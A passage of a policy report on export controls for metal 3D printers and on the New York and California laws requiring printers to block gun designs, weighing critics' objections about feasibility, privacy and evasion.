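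BIS exempted countries one at a time because the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would normally coordinate such controls, had not adopted 2B910. Yet *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that Wassenaar's control list includes certain printers, their lasers and metal powders. Both can be true if the listed printers differ from those in 2B910. The primer adds that disagreement among Wassenaar's members has blocked some updates. The controls of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries, don't mention 3D printing, but those on specially designed production equipment could cover some printers.

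The EU's November 2025 update to its control list covered items that EU members supported controlling but the international regimes couldn't agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège (2025). The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists a new entry for 3D printing equipment, 2B510, and another for metal powders. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) confirms that the equipment entry is for metal printers.

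Many of the new EU numbers match the American ones, with a 5 in place of a 9. Printers are 2B510 on the EU list and 2B910 on the American one, and quantum computers are 4A506 and 4A906. The lists probably grew out of the same negotiations, although their technical limits could differ. The EU list applies in Germany too, which makes controls in Europe more uniform. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* had warned that separate national measures on emerging technologies could create a patchwork.

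Another EU update, which took effect on 20 November 2026, added equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). It also added equipment for EUV lithography and wafer cleaning to the separate semiconductor part of the list.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen point out that export lists mostly leave out cheaper printers, even though these can also make military items. Adding them would mean requiring export licenses for a very common consumer product.

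### New York's and California's laws on gun printing

Laws in New York and California would require new printers of this cheaper kind to check each design and block any that would produce a gun. The requirements don't apply yet because neither state has established that the technology works.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| What printers must block | Illegal guns and gun parts | Guns and devices that convert them into machine guns |
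| Who develops the standard | A state working group | ASTM International, a private standards body |
| What has to happen first | A finding that blocking is feasible, then state rules | A published standard, a finding that blocking is feasible, then state rules |
| Start of the requirement | 2029 or later | No fixed date |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law as part of the state budget. The Division of Criminal Justice Services leads the working group that will recommend standards. Once the state turns these into rules, it can act against companies that sell non-compliant printers. Other parts of the law don't depend on blocking technology. The law makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute blueprints for illegal printed guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, a trade press article. Police must also report the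 printed guns they recover.

California's law, Assembly Bill 2047, takes longer to reach its main requirement, a ban on selling printers without blocking technology. By July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard. If ASTM has, the department must decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible. If it does, the department has up to 24 months to publish guidance or rules, and the ban starts a year later.

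If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027, immediately judged it feasible and then took the full 24 months, the ban would start in mid-2030. A standard published just before July 2029 could delay it until mid-2032. If ASTM hasn't published one by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never start.

California's legislators removed much of the original bill:

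- a requirement for manufacturers to submit a form for every make and model, confirming that it complied
- a public list of the printers with valid forms
- fines of up to $25,000 per violation
- an exemption for printers sold only to certain industrial companies and government contractors

The bill's public list would have been its closest thing to a register, but it would have covered printer models, not individual machines or their owners. The final law allows, but does not require, the department to set up self-certification.

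Because the industrial exemption was removed, it is unclear which professional machines the law covers. California defines a 3D printer as a device that builds up layers of "a resin or similar material", a phrase that may or may not cover metal. The law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department can add other exemptions.

### Background checks for printer buyers

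Licensed gun dealers in the United States have to run background checks on buyers, but people who make guns at home can avoid these checks. In 2023, New York State Assembly bill A8132 proposed background checks for buyers of certain printers that could make gun parts. The law that Governor Hochul signed in 2026 instead puts the main duty on printer manufacturers.

A background check might stop someone with a disqualifying criminal record from buying a printer in a shop. It wouldn't show what other buyers printed, and it wouldn't show where a printer went after the sale unless the law also required owners to report resales. Buyers could also assemble a printer from parts.

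### Would the blocking technology work?

Supporters of the state laws say existing rules don't deal well with guns made at home. Police and other agencies sent federal authorities almost 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2023, compared with about 1,600 in 2017, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). The Justice Department report behind these figures doesn't specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers, so the figures don't show how much printers contributed to the increase.

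Hochul wants to close what she calls the "plastic pipeline" of untraceable guns. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, argues that regulating both printers and gun files would make it harder to produce illegal weapons. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's bill, wants to stop the guns "at the source". Even an imperfect filter could help, because some people who would otherwise print a gun from a downloaded file might give up if the printer blocked it.

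The filter would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject close matches. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software and could benefit from the laws, says the technology is ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says his group supports the legislation but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

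The printer itself may struggle to recognise a gun, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Most printers receive a list of movements, such as "move from A to B while squeezing out plastic", rather than a picture of the finished object. The list for one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. EFF says many printers' computers are too weak to turn such a list back into a shape and compare it with a library of gun designs.

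That would leave manufacturers with two main options. They could send every file to an online service for checking, which would expose private designs, or they could make printers accept only files prepared by approved software. Under the second option, owners would depend on that software even if the manufacturer stopped updating it or went out of business.

EFF also thinks people could easily evade the filter by slightly changing a design, or by printing an incomplete part and finishing it by hand. A skilled user could work out how to do this and share the file, so others wouldn't need the same skill. Officials could add each workaround to the library, but only after they learned of it. The filter would probably deter some casual users for a while, but do little to stop anyone willing to look for a newer file.

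The burden of screening would fall mostly on people who aren't making guns. A filter strict enough to catch altered gun designs would also reject some toys and film props, because these often look like guns. Critics also worry about the effect on schools and small businesses. EFF warns that companies could later use the same screening to block replacement parts by claiming trademark or copyright violations.

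Some of EFF's objections apply more to earlier proposals than to the final laws. For example, EFF criticised state lists of approved printers, which California no longer requires. It also warned that owners might be unable to resell older printers, creating more electronic waste. The concerns about privacy and software restrictions still apply, but how serious they are will depend on technical standards that don't exist yet.

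### A few machines or millions

Decker estimates that the world has more than 3 million 3D printers, up from about 30,000 in 2012. That is roughly 9,500 for every EUV machine that ASML lists as in use. Some printers cost only a few hundred dollars. Unlike ASML with its EUV machines, no single company could list every 3D printer.

Desktop 3D printers are hard to regulate because there are so many of them and because many use open designs and software, so an owner can replace a part or program that enforces a restriction. A state law that applies only to new sales doesn't cover existing printers, and a buyer may be able to get an unrestricted one in another state. Registering desktop printers would take an enormous amount of work and still miss the people most determined to avoid it.

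Industrial metal printers are much easier to control. They are expensive, fewer companies make them, and most buyers are businesses that a licensing office can investigate. But a buyer could avoid the licence requirement under 2B910 by choosing a printer without feedback control, then adding sensors and software later. The American rule covers specially designed components, but an ordinary industrial camera probably wouldn't count as one.

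A register of metal printers would also need more information than export licences provide. Exporters don't need a licence to send a listed printer to an exempt country, and the export rules don't cover a printer that a Chinese company builds and sells at home. Officials would need separate reports to track these printers. Collecting those reports might be manageable for a few specialised models, and worthwhile if those models became essential to making advanced chips.

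Blocking particular designs would be even less useful for controlling chipmaking than for controlling guns. Gun parts have known shapes, and many of their design files are public. A cooling manifold for a lithography scanner may look much like one for any other industrial machine. To recognise it, a filter would need a library of designs from ASML and its suppliers, and that library would be very useful to anyone trying to copy a scanner.
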